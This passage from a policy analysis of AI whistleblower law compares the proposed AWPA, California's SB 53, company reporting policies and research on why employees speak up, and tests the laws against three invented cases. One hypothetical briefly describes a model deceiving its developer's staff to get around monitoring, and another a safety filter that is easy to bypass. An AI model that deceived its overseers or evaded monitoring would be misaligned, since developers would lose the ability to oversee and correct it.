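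An employer would object that nobody knows what unvested shares in a private company will be worth, and that doubling a guess could produce a windfall. But courts already have to value shares in disputes over pay, as the California court did in *Shah v. Skillz*. Congress could also double only the salary and award equity once, which would fully compensate the worker without adding a bonus for a rising share price.

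Gitau and colleagues also mention accelerated vesting, under which a successful whistleblower would receive future equity early. They see it as an incentive to report, like the SEC's awards. Accelerated vesting would be much harder to defend as compensation.

### Visa holders

Many AI researchers work in the United States on temporary visas such as the H-1B, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. A visa holder who loses their job usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, obtain a different status or leave. Under the AWPA, they would have to give the Labor Department 180 days to act on a complaint before going to court, so they might have to leave the country four months before they could sue. Dismissal can also undo years of progress towards permanent residence.

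Gitau and colleagues propose treating it as retaliation when an employer withdraws or doesn't renew a worker's visa petition because of a protected report. A worker who made a credible case could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Ganz and Koch also want temporary lawful presence for whistleblowers.

Critics could say that this gives people who expect to lose their jobs a reason to file a complaint. Requiring a credible, documented case should exclude some of those complaints. The political objection may be harder to answer, because adding immigration rules could cost the AWPA some of its Republican support. Gitau and colleagues model their text on the POWER Act, which they call a direct precedent, but Congress has never passed that bill. Congress could still help visa holders with a smaller change, such as having the Labor Department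 decide their cases first.

### An anti-impediment rule

A confidentiality agreement couldn't override a worker's rights under the AWPA. But an employer could still include a clause that seemed to forbid reports, and many employees would believe it. Gitau and colleagues want a ban on such clauses, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It would apply to any agreement that someone "could reasonably" read as restricting a protected report, even if the company never enforced it.

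Companies might object that the new ban would punish careless drafting, since old templates can stay in use for years. It would, but a company could protect itself by adding one sentence to each contract. The more practical problem is that the proposed fines apply only to violations of the bill's retaliation section. For the ban to deter companies, Congress would have to put it in that section or give it a separate penalty.

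### Fines and prison

The AWPA would make an employer that retaliates against a whistleblower compensate the worker, but would not fine the employer. Gitau and colleagues compare a payout of $600,000 with the $6 billion a year that a company spends on stock for its staff, or 0.01% of that spending. They propose fines of up to $10,000 per violation for individuals and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for organisations, which is $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

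A fine of that size for one unfair demotion would look excessive, although 1% is a maximum. It would also make companies fight every case harder, which would hurt whistleblowers who want a quick settlement.

The paper's criminal penalties are more doubtful. An individual who knowingly and wilfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the offence involved force or threats, or if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. Reports of danger are the main reason for the bill, so the five-year maximum would apply in many ordinary cases. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions but think the penalties would deter managers, who don't pay the company's damages themselves. They cite criminal provisions in California and Oklahoma. But the similar federal crime in Sarbanes-Oxley has led to few prosecutions, which suggests that managers may not find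 the threat very credible.

### Whether to protect disclosure to the press

Two papers published in July 2026 by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, disagree about whether the United States should protect public disclosures, such as those to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose this protection. Ganz and Koch, who also co-authored the Gitau paper, advise against it because it is unprecedented in the United States.

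Under the proposal, an employee could go public in any of three situations:

- They have already reported the matter, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- They reasonably believe that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believe that official channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

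The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues argue that unless the law protects public disclosure, employees must either keep using channels that may have failed or lose all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavy regulation, reasoning that companies could innovate freely if insiders could warn the public quickly.

The claim about precedent is too strong, because federal employees can already go to the press under some conditions, as Robert MacLean did over the air marshals. Giving the same right to staff of private companies under a federal law of this kind would be new. The case for protecting AI company staff is arguably stronger, because their employer is not answerable to voters in the way an air marshal's is.

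The better argument against the proposal is that publication can't be undone. An agency can keep secret a list of prompts that get weapons advice from a model, but if a newspaper publishes the list, its readers can use it. The conditions are also loose enough that, after the dismissals at OpenAI, many employees there could say they reasonably feared retaliation and go straight to a reporter. The proposal excludes classified information but not trade secrets or dangerous technical details.

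The EU's directive partly addresses this by protecting whistleblowers from liability only for disclosures they reasonably believe are necessary to reveal the breach. A similar condition in American law could let an employee tell a newspaper that a model had failed its weapons tests, without protecting anyone who publishes the prompts. This would be a reasonable compromise, but it could make the AWPA harder to pass, and the bill's supporters may prefer to secure protection for reports to government first.

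### Leaks, weak claims and powerless agencies

No leading AI company appears to have taken a public position on the AWPA. During the debate over SB 53, trade groups opposed whistleblower rules that apply to only one industry, and AI companies warned that staff might reveal proprietary information. They would probably raise the same objections to a federal law.

The AWPA limits the risk of leaks by protecting only reports to managers and public officials. Reports of weak security could also help a company protect its models from theft. However, the bill does not require recipients to keep reports secret. Federal officials commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without authorisation, but the Constitution protects members of Congress from liability for what they disclose in legislative proceedings. Ganz and Koch want authorities to have systems that keep both the report and the reporter's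 identity confidential. Such systems would reassure both companies and whistleblowers.

Sceptics also worry that people who expect to lose their jobs will invent a safety concern. The AWPA's breadth gives them some grounds, since it covers any federal violation "related to or committed during" the use of AI, at almost any employer. A warehouse worker whose scheduling software broke federal wage law could claim to be an AI whistleblower. However, the bill requires a reasonable belief and offers no reward for tips, and an employer can win by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Gitau and colleagues propose copying California's presumption of retaliation within 90 days of a report, which would make weak claims somewhat more attractive, though an employer could rebut the presumption.

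The hardest objection to answer is that the government may be unable to act on the reports. The Labor Department can decide whether a company punished a whistleblower, but it doesn't regulate AI models, and no federal agency has a general power to stop a dangerous release. Ganz and Koch write that an agency with the power to act is as important as whistleblower protection. The Great American AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than normal government rates. It would also let the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general seek injunctions against violations.

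Supporters of the AWPA can reply that officials and legislators need to hear about dangers before they can write good rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a related point in the announcement by Sen. Coons's office (2025), saying that employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may endanger the public. This is a good reason to protect employees now, but it would do little to reassure someone who risks their career to report a model due for release next week.

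## Company reporting channels and evidence on what makes people speak

Most employees who find a problem report it inside the company before they consider going to a regulator, so the company's reporting rules often matter before any whistleblower law does. In 2024, the Right to Warn signatories asked for a safe and anonymous way to make such reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published reporting policies, but most of their competitors have not.

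### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI first published its reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. The policy covers employees, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes misconduct, which mostly means breaking the law or company rules, from AI safety concerns. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. It doesn't have to involve a broken rule or a minimum number of victims, so staff can report far more dangers under this policy than SB 53 protects them for reporting.

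At OpenAI, a team such as Compliance or Security investigates reports of misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may check 30 to 45 days later whether the person has faced retaliation for reporting.

When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets deadlines only in its section on misconduct. An employee who thinks a release is dangerous may learn only that the responsible executive knew of the risk and approved it. This process is a reasonable way to settle an honest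 technical disagreement, but it is little help if the executive's judgement is the problem.

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who makes a report based on a reasonable belief. Staff may also report to an outside authority, such as Congress or the California attorney general's hotline, without telling OpenAI first. The policy does not list outside evaluators among these authorities, and it mentions journalists only in its appendix for the European Union, where the law sometimes protects public disclosure. Under the same policy, OpenAI asks staff to report colleagues who leak to the media or mishandle restricted data. It gave a similar reason for dismissing the three safety researchers later that year.

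AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version of its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version at least partly met eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. The paper also found that the policy has no appeal process and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for its internal channel.

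AIWI also doubts that staff could enforce the promise not to retaliate, because a promise in a policy may not override at-will employment. An employee who relies on the policy may therefore still need legal protection from a statute.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier version because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the person reporting. The compliance team now coordinates the process, but AIWI could not tell how independent it is from the lawyers and executives.

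### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. A separate, unpublished internal policy covers breaches of the law and other company rules.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the company's original policy, which let staff report anonymously through an outside supplier's software. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, and reports about him went to the company's president. The policy was written for employees and board members but also seemed to cover research partners, which could include evaluators. An update in early 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

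An officer who oversees the framework will understand a technical report quickly, but may also have approved the decision being criticised. Sending complaints about the officer to the president only partly solves this, since both are senior executives with an interest in the company's success. A channel to someone outside management would be safer for a report about a major release.

Anthropic has also promised to monitor how well the policy works through internal and external reviews. AIWI says no other leading AI company had publicly made such a commitment.

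### What the other companies have published

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. By December, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published a full policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine companies' whistleblowing arrangements out of 10 on 29 points. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, used published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

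| Company | What the public can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | Short statements | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | 0 |
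| Z.ai | Nothing found | 0 |

Much of Google's score rests on answers that nobody outside the company can check, which is a weakness in this method. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google said its policy fully protects staff who go to outsiders when internal channels fail. The question gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples. Google also said its contracts include clauses limiting public disclosure. Both answers could be true if the policy overrides the contracts, but Google's code of conduct does not make clear whether it does, and the detailed policies are internal. The index still gave Google full marks for protecting public disclosure.

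OpenAI gave the same two answers, added that its policy specifically protects reports to government bodies, and received half marks. Anthropic told the institute in 2026 that its agreements contain no confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter safety disclosures. This statement goes further than its published commitment, which covers only non-disparagement.

xAI's answers described much weaker protection. Its policy explicitly covered only violations of law, and protected outside reports only if they went to a competent regulator. Asked in an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) why the policy was private, the company replied that it applied only to xAI employees. Anyone considering a job there would still have good reason to read it.

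Meta told the institute that it was developing a separate procedure for reporting AI dangers and breaches of its safety framework. Reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Staff could report anonymously, but the chief AI officer may be responsible for the decision that worries them.

None of the nine companies received any points for measuring how well its reporting system works. AIWI wants them to publish the number of reports, the outcomes and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

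### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is very little good evidence on what AI company staff think of these channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former insiders interviewed did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. One former insider said managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training.

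AIWI gives no sample size or response rate for this research, so readers can't tell whether these views are common. People who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably unhappier with their employers than the average researcher, but the most frightened employees may refuse to take part. The sample could therefore be biased in either direction.

AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University. AIWI invites staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say what stops them from speaking up. To keep out impostors, it recruits through particular routes, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer and looks for contradictory responses. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. This protects them but could make it impossible to compare companies. AIWI promises a report, but no results appear to be public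 yet.

Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they worried about their employers' approach to AI. He gives no sample size, and worry about AI development differs from distrust of a reporting channel.

Companies could collect better evidence themselves. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for a company to survey staff anonymously and find that at least 70% agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its index lists no such survey from any of the nine companies. An old survey would be a poor measure of trust at OpenAI today. Korbak and others wrote in October that their own dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, though they are not neutral witnesses.

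### The risks of reporting internally

AIWI cites two figures from American securities cases to explain why staff should be careful. About 75% of people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC:

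(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

But award recipients are a small and unusually successful group, so this ratio is only illustrative. Internal reporting may also look more dangerous than it is, because companies often never learn who went straight to the SEC and so can't punish them.

AIWI has also studied six named whistleblowers in AI and technology. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI found that some change at the company followed in every case. Shane Jones, for example, warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual content. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features.

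These cases cannot show how often internal reporting fails. When a manager fixes a problem after a quiet warning, the employee has no reason to go public, and researchers never hear of the case.

The best evidence that internal channels can help comes from ordinary companies. In a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not have caused this difference, since well-run firms may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws. Still, the finding suggests that an AI company should not treat a low number of reports as proof that nothing is wrong.

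### Contracts that work without being enforceable

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, uses a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers to test whether noncompete clauses change what people do even when they are unenforceable. These clauses forbid employees to leave for a competitor. Some states enforce them, and others, such as California, generally do not.

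Workers with noncompetes were less likely to change jobs, and those who moved were less likely to join a competitor. This was true even in states that do not enforce the clauses. Employers tried to recruit these workers about as often as they did other workers, but the workers often gave the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Their beliefs about whether their employer would sue also helped predict their decisions.

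The study compares different people, so some of the gap could reflect the kinds of workers and jobs that have noncompetes. The workers' own explanations make it less likely that this explains the whole gap. The finding is relevant to Google's assurance that it does not enforce the non-disparagement clause against former DeepMind staff, because if people obey clauses that courts would reject, a company can benefit from an old clause without going to court.

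Confidentiality agreements could deter people from speaking even more than noncompetes deter them from changing jobs. Someone who breaks a noncompete gets a new job, whereas someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement to warn the public usually gets nothing. But a warning, unlike a new job, can be anonymous, which reduces the deterrent.

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied what workers said about their employers after California, Illinois and New Jersey restricted agreements that stopped workers from discussing unlawful conduct such as harassment. The economists compared reviews from before and after the laws changed on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously, with other states as a control group. After the restrictions, workers posted more negative information about their employers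 and hid fewer details about themselves.

This is stronger evidence than the noncompete survey because the law changed for everyone in a state, whatever kind of worker they were. It also shows that these agreements can affect even anonymous speech. But complaining online about a bad manager requires no secret documents and carries little risk of a trade secret claim, so a ban on gag clauses would probably free AI staff to criticise their companies in general terms more than it would lead them to reveal test results.

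### Who detects fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credits employees with about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators also found many cases. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that, as a result of speaking up, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

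The study covers only frauds that came to light, and the same three economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If employees know about many of the rest and stay silent, they may be good at detecting fraud but report only a small part of what they see.

Campaigners for AI whistleblower laws often use a larger figure. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal, write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The numbers match those in the 2016 *Report to the Nations* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, which attributes 39.1% of cases to tips and 16.5% to internal audit.

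That report is based on 2,410 cases described by fraud examiners who chose to answer a survey. It measures how each known fraud first came to light, not what share of all fraud anyone catches. Tips also came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Employees supplied about 51.5% of them, so identified employees accounted for roughly

0.391 × 0.515 ≈ 20%

of cases, which is only a little more than internal audit.

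The figure is also weak evidence for whistleblower laws. The survey did not compare places with strong and weak legal protection, so it cannot show that protection produced the tips. The cases were also mostly frauds against the employer, such as stealing money or taking bribes from a supplier. A company usually wants to hear about fraud against itself, whereas a researcher who warns that a profitable model is unsafe is asking the company to give something up.

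### Rewards and the cost of retaliation

Dyck and colleagues also found signs that money encourages employees to report. Health care companies do much of their business with the government, so their employees can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were not available. However, health care differs from those industries in other ways, and its sample was small.

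Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested whether larger rewards just attract bad claims, using differences in how favourably federal courts treated whistleblowers under the False Claims Act. Where the financial incentives were greater, people filed more lawsuits, and a larger share of the suits ended in a settlement. If rewards had mainly attracted worthless claims, that share should have fallen.

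The effect of the SEC's awards is harder to measure because the programme began nationwide all at once. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already exposed through state false claims laws. They estimated that the SEC programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22% in the newly exposed group relative to the other. The estimate depends on the two groups otherwise following similar trends, and it measures deterrence, not how many more people spoke up.

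Reducing the financial harm of retaliation can also encourage reports. In another 2021 study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety when their state raised unemployment benefits. This evidence is closer to the situation at AI companies than the fraud research, because the workers were reporting physical dangers and did not stand to win a reward. But unemployment benefits are very small compared with an AI engineer's pay.

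### From fraud to uncertain technical dangers

The research on contracts probably applies best to AI companies, because an employee who reads a threatening clause has to guess whether the company will sue, regardless of whether the secret is a bribe or a failed safety test. AI researchers can afford better legal advice than most workers in the noncompete survey, but they also have more to lose. OpenAI's exit papers are consistent with this research, since most people signed them.

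Figures on the share of fraud that employees detect apply much less well to AI warnings. An investigator can usually establish whether money is missing or an invoice is false. A prediction that a model will help someone build a weapon may be reasonable even if no attack happens, and experts with the same test results can disagree about it. We therefore cannot use fraud research to estimate how many AI warnings would be right, or how many false alarms a regulator would receive for each useful one. Reports that a company hid a test result or broke a written commitment are much closer to the fraud cases, because investigators can check them against records.

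The SEC's whistleblower rewards would also be difficult to copy. They are funded by penalties, but a danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty, and a successful warning may leave no visible harm from which to calculate a reward. A fixed payment for each warning would avoid this problem but would give people a reason to exaggerate. Rewards could work better for proven violations of safety laws, if the penalties were large enough to pay for them.

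The usual findings are even less certain to apply to leading AI companies because there are so few of them. A researcher with a reputation for disloyalty may have only a handful of other places to do the same work. But these researchers are also in great demand, and some joined their companies because they were worried about AI. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows that some will risk a large loss to speak freely, but it doesn't show how many would.

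## Three disclosures tested against each law

The three cases below are hypothetical and use the law as of early December 2026. In each, the company is a large AI developer in San Francisco with no listed shares and no federal contracts. Everyone involved has signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

### Invented case one: a researcher warns a member of Congress

A safety researcher finds that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The company plans to release the model in three weeks behind a filter that she has found easy to bypass. Its published framework allows the release, it has told the public nothing false, and no other law prohibits the release. She describes the danger to a member of Congress. Something this serious might realistically break no safety law. Pho reports that, according to the state, even the Hugging Face break-in did not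 meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

Her confidentiality agreement covers unpublished test results, so on its face it forbids the conversation. SB 53 bars the company from enforcing the agreement against a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to a "federal authority". She is almost certainly a covered employee, but LawAI warns that "federal authority", which the law does not define, may not include members of Congress. Section 1102.5 supports her reading because it uses the narrower phrase "government or law enforcement agency", which suggests that the legislature meant something wider in SB 53. The company could reply that an authority is a body with power to act on a report, and that a single legislator lacks that power.

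The federal trade secret immunity doesn't help her, because she suspects no violation of law. The company would still have to prove that she revealed a trade secret. Saying that the model can help someone make a nerve agent probably doesn't reveal one, but handing over the test prompts or explaining how the company trained the model might.

If the company dismisses her, her claim under SB 53 depends on the same term, "federal authority". Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation, and the finance laws require that the company deceived investors. She could also sue for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy. Luskin thinks this option gives AI employees in California significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds, though she adds that SB 53 is unclear about whether it preserves such claims. The researcher has a reasonable case, but she can't be sure of protection when she decides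 to speak.

The AWPA would remove the doubt about the recipient, since the U.S. Senate text names "any Member of Congress". It also sets no minimum number of victims. But she would need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the company would point to its filter. Her best answer would be her evidence that people can bypass it. The bill would not give her immunity from a trade secret claim.

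Under SB 53, she would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law's list includes expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and one nerve agent attack could plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The definition that FindLaw reproduces requires only a "foreseeable and material risk", so she doesn't have to show that an attack is probable. A 2% chance might be enough, although no court is known to have decided how small a material risk can be.

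She would then have to show that her warning contributed to the dismissal. A judge could order the company to keep employing her while the case continues, but the company could still dismiss her for unrelated conduct, according to the text of section 1107.1 on FindLaw.

Several changes to the facts would give her a clearer answer:

- **A different recipient.** SB 53 would clearly protect the same warning to California's attorney general. It would not protect one sent to the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies report their incidents there. LawAI notes that employees can report only violations to that office.
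- **A federal contract.** The contractor laws name members of Congress and protect reports of danger. Read literally, they would cover her even if the government never used this model.
- **A job in New York.** Section 740 would protect her if she had first made a good-faith effort to tell the company, or if an exception applied.
- **A job in London.** Members of Parliament are on the British list of recipients, but members of Congress are not. She would have to meet the stricter conditions for telling an outsider.
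- **A model that deceives its developer.** If the model had deceived staff to get around monitoring during ordinary work, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have had to report it within 15 days even if nobody was hurt. If it had not, she would be reporting a violation, and the trade secret immunity would apply.

### Invented case two: an engineer reports a broken promise

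An engineer runs the company's training computers and has no safety duties. In its published framework, the company promises to run new hacking tests before staff use any new model internally. She sees from the logs that staff have used a new model for a month and that nobody ran the tests. She reports this to California's attorney general.

Neither California statute clearly overrides her confidentiality agreement, because SB 53's limits on contracts apply only to covered employees, and she probably isn't one. A court would probably still refuse to enforce the agreement, since the public-policy defence is strongest for people who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

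The trade secret immunity covers her if she discloses the information in confidence and solely to report the suspected violation. The remaining risk is that section 1102.5 has an exception for employers who act against staff over trade secrets, so the company could say it dismissed her for revealing how its computing systems work. She can reduce this risk by sending the attorney general the framework's promise and the relevant dates, but not the logs.

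Section 1102.5 otherwise protects her well. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, so the skipped tests are a suspected violation of state law. She has also chosen the right recipient, because only the attorney general can sue over such a breach, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

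Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) also bars the company from punishing the engineer because it thinks she "may disclose" something, or because she refuses to take part in a violation. A later employer may not punish her for the report either. If her husband works at the same company, it may not retaliate against him. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, and notes that couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. On this point, the engineer has better protection than a safety researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law.

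The AWPA would add little, because the company broke a state law and the only legal violations the bill covers are federal. It might help her if the skipped tests also left a substantial danger unaddressed. If the broken promise had been to protect model weights from theft, the bill would cover the breach as a security vulnerability, even if it broke no law.

She doesn't have to prove that the company violated its framework, only that she had reasonable cause to believe it did. Reasonable cause is fairly easy to show here because the promise is precise. If the framework had promised tests "where appropriate", the company could argue that no reasonable engineer would have seen a violation. She would also have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and a court would presume it did if the company dismissed her within 90 days of the report.

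*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies verify their claims. Officials may struggle to verify those claims without insiders. In its suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An engineer who told officials which logs exist would help them request the right records.

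If the promise had appeared only in an internal policy, breaking it would not by itself violate SB 53. The engineer could still use section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed that her company had unlawfully misled the public. The California suit makes a similar claim against OpenAI, alleging that it broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it had adequate safeguards.

If the company were publicly traded and had told shareholders that it followed its framework, her report might concern securities fraud. But Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to managers, federal agencies and Congress, so it would not cover a report made only to California's attorney general. Dodd-Frank would protect her only if she reported to the SEC.

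Her position would be weaker if she worked in New York. LawAI says that California's Labor Code applies only to employees whose contracts fall under California law, and New York's framework duties do not begin until January 2027. Until then, she would have to argue that section 740 covers a breach of another state's law, which is uncertain.

### Invented case three: an evaluator's employee talks to a journalist

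A researcher in Berkeley works for a non-profit that tests the company's models under an unpaid agreement. He learns that the company ran five tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and published only the three with reassuring results. He tells a journalist.

His contract with the non-profit probably forbids this, and so does the non-profit's contract with the company. If he never signed anything with the company, the company may be unable to sue him for breach of contract, but it could sue the non-profit or end its access. That gives the non-profit a strong reason to dismiss him, even if it agrees with him about the tests. The public-policy defence is weak for disclosures to the press, as the 2025 ruling in favour of the testing company UL suggests.

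The company can bring a trade secret claim even if it never employed him, and the immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists. The fact that the company left out two results is probably not a trade secret, but the results themselves might be, especially if they reveal how the model works.

No American whistleblower law appears to protect him. SB 53 covers only the developer's own employees, and section 1102.5 does not protect disclosures to the press.

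The AWPA as currently drafted would not protect him either, because the company does not pay him, a journalist is not a permitted recipient, and misleading the public about the tests may violate only state law. Gitau and colleagues list selective reporting of results among the things that an evaluator's staff might discover. To protect him, Congress would have to adopt at least two of their amendments, one for evaluators and one for public disclosure. He would also need their amendment on state law unless he could show a federal violation or a danger that the company had not dealt with. Under their version, his employer would include any organisation that can influence his work under a written contract, paid or unpaid, so the law could stop the company from pressing the non-profit to remove him.

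Since he has no retaliation claim, he would mostly be defending himself. In a contract case, he would have to persuade a judge that public policy clearly outweighs the promise of confidentiality. In a trade secret case, the company would have to prove that what he revealed was secret and valuable.

His position would improve most if he told California's attorney general instead. Publishing three results out of five could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces. He would have the trade secret immunity because it covers any individual. Section 1102.5 might also stop the non-profit from dismissing him, because its wording does not require the violation to be his employer's. The section probably would not stop the company from ending the non-profit's access.

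His conversation with the journalist would not gain protection if the company were publicly listed or held a federal contract. Sarbanes-Oxley and the contractor laws cover some people who work for a company's contractors, but they do not protect disclosures to the press.

If a staffing agency had supplied him to work on the company's own test team, he could argue that the company was his employer too. Section 1102.5, as published by Justia, covers some businesses that get workers this way. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, from San Francisco Public Press, reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the argument could matter to many people. He would still have to report to an official or a suitable manager.

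European law is the most favourable to him. If he worked in Berlin and reasonably believed that the omission breached the AI Act, he could go to the press after an authority had failed to act in time, or at once if he reasonably saw an imminent danger to the public. It is uncertain how easily a German court could stop a Californian company from punishing his employer. In London, he could go to the press if he met the conditions for telling outsiders, and his case would be stronger if he had told his employer first.

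### The laws compared

The table covers laws that AI company staff or evaluators might use. The AWPA is still only a bill.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret immunity | Any individual | Suspected violations of law | US officials or an attorney, in confidence | No trade secret liability, but no protection from dismissal |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies and their contractors; unpaid evaluators uncertain | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Job back, lost pay, legal fees |
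| Dodd-Frank | Staff of listed and private companies | Securities violations | The SEC | Job back, double lost pay |
| Federal contractor laws | Staff of contractors and subcontractors | Violations linked to a contract; dangers, though commercial products are uncertain | Congress, inspectors general, some other officials and managers | Job back, lost pay, legal fees |
| California section 1102.5 | Employees; some agency workers uncertain | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate; single members of Congress uncertain | Damages, legal fees, up to $10,000 penalty |
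| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Employees who handle critical safety risks; exact limits uncertain | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues; Congress uncertain | Injunction and legal fees; damages uncertain |
| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Job back, lost pay, up to $10,000 penalty, sometimes punitive damages |
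| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work that EU law governs | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or authorities; the public under conditions | Varies by country |
| British 1998 act | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers, cover-ups | Employer or listed bodies; others, including the press, under conditions | Compensation with no upper limit |
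| AWPA (bill) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Federal violations, dangers the company failed to address, security lapses | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Job back, double back pay, damages; unvested equity uncertain |
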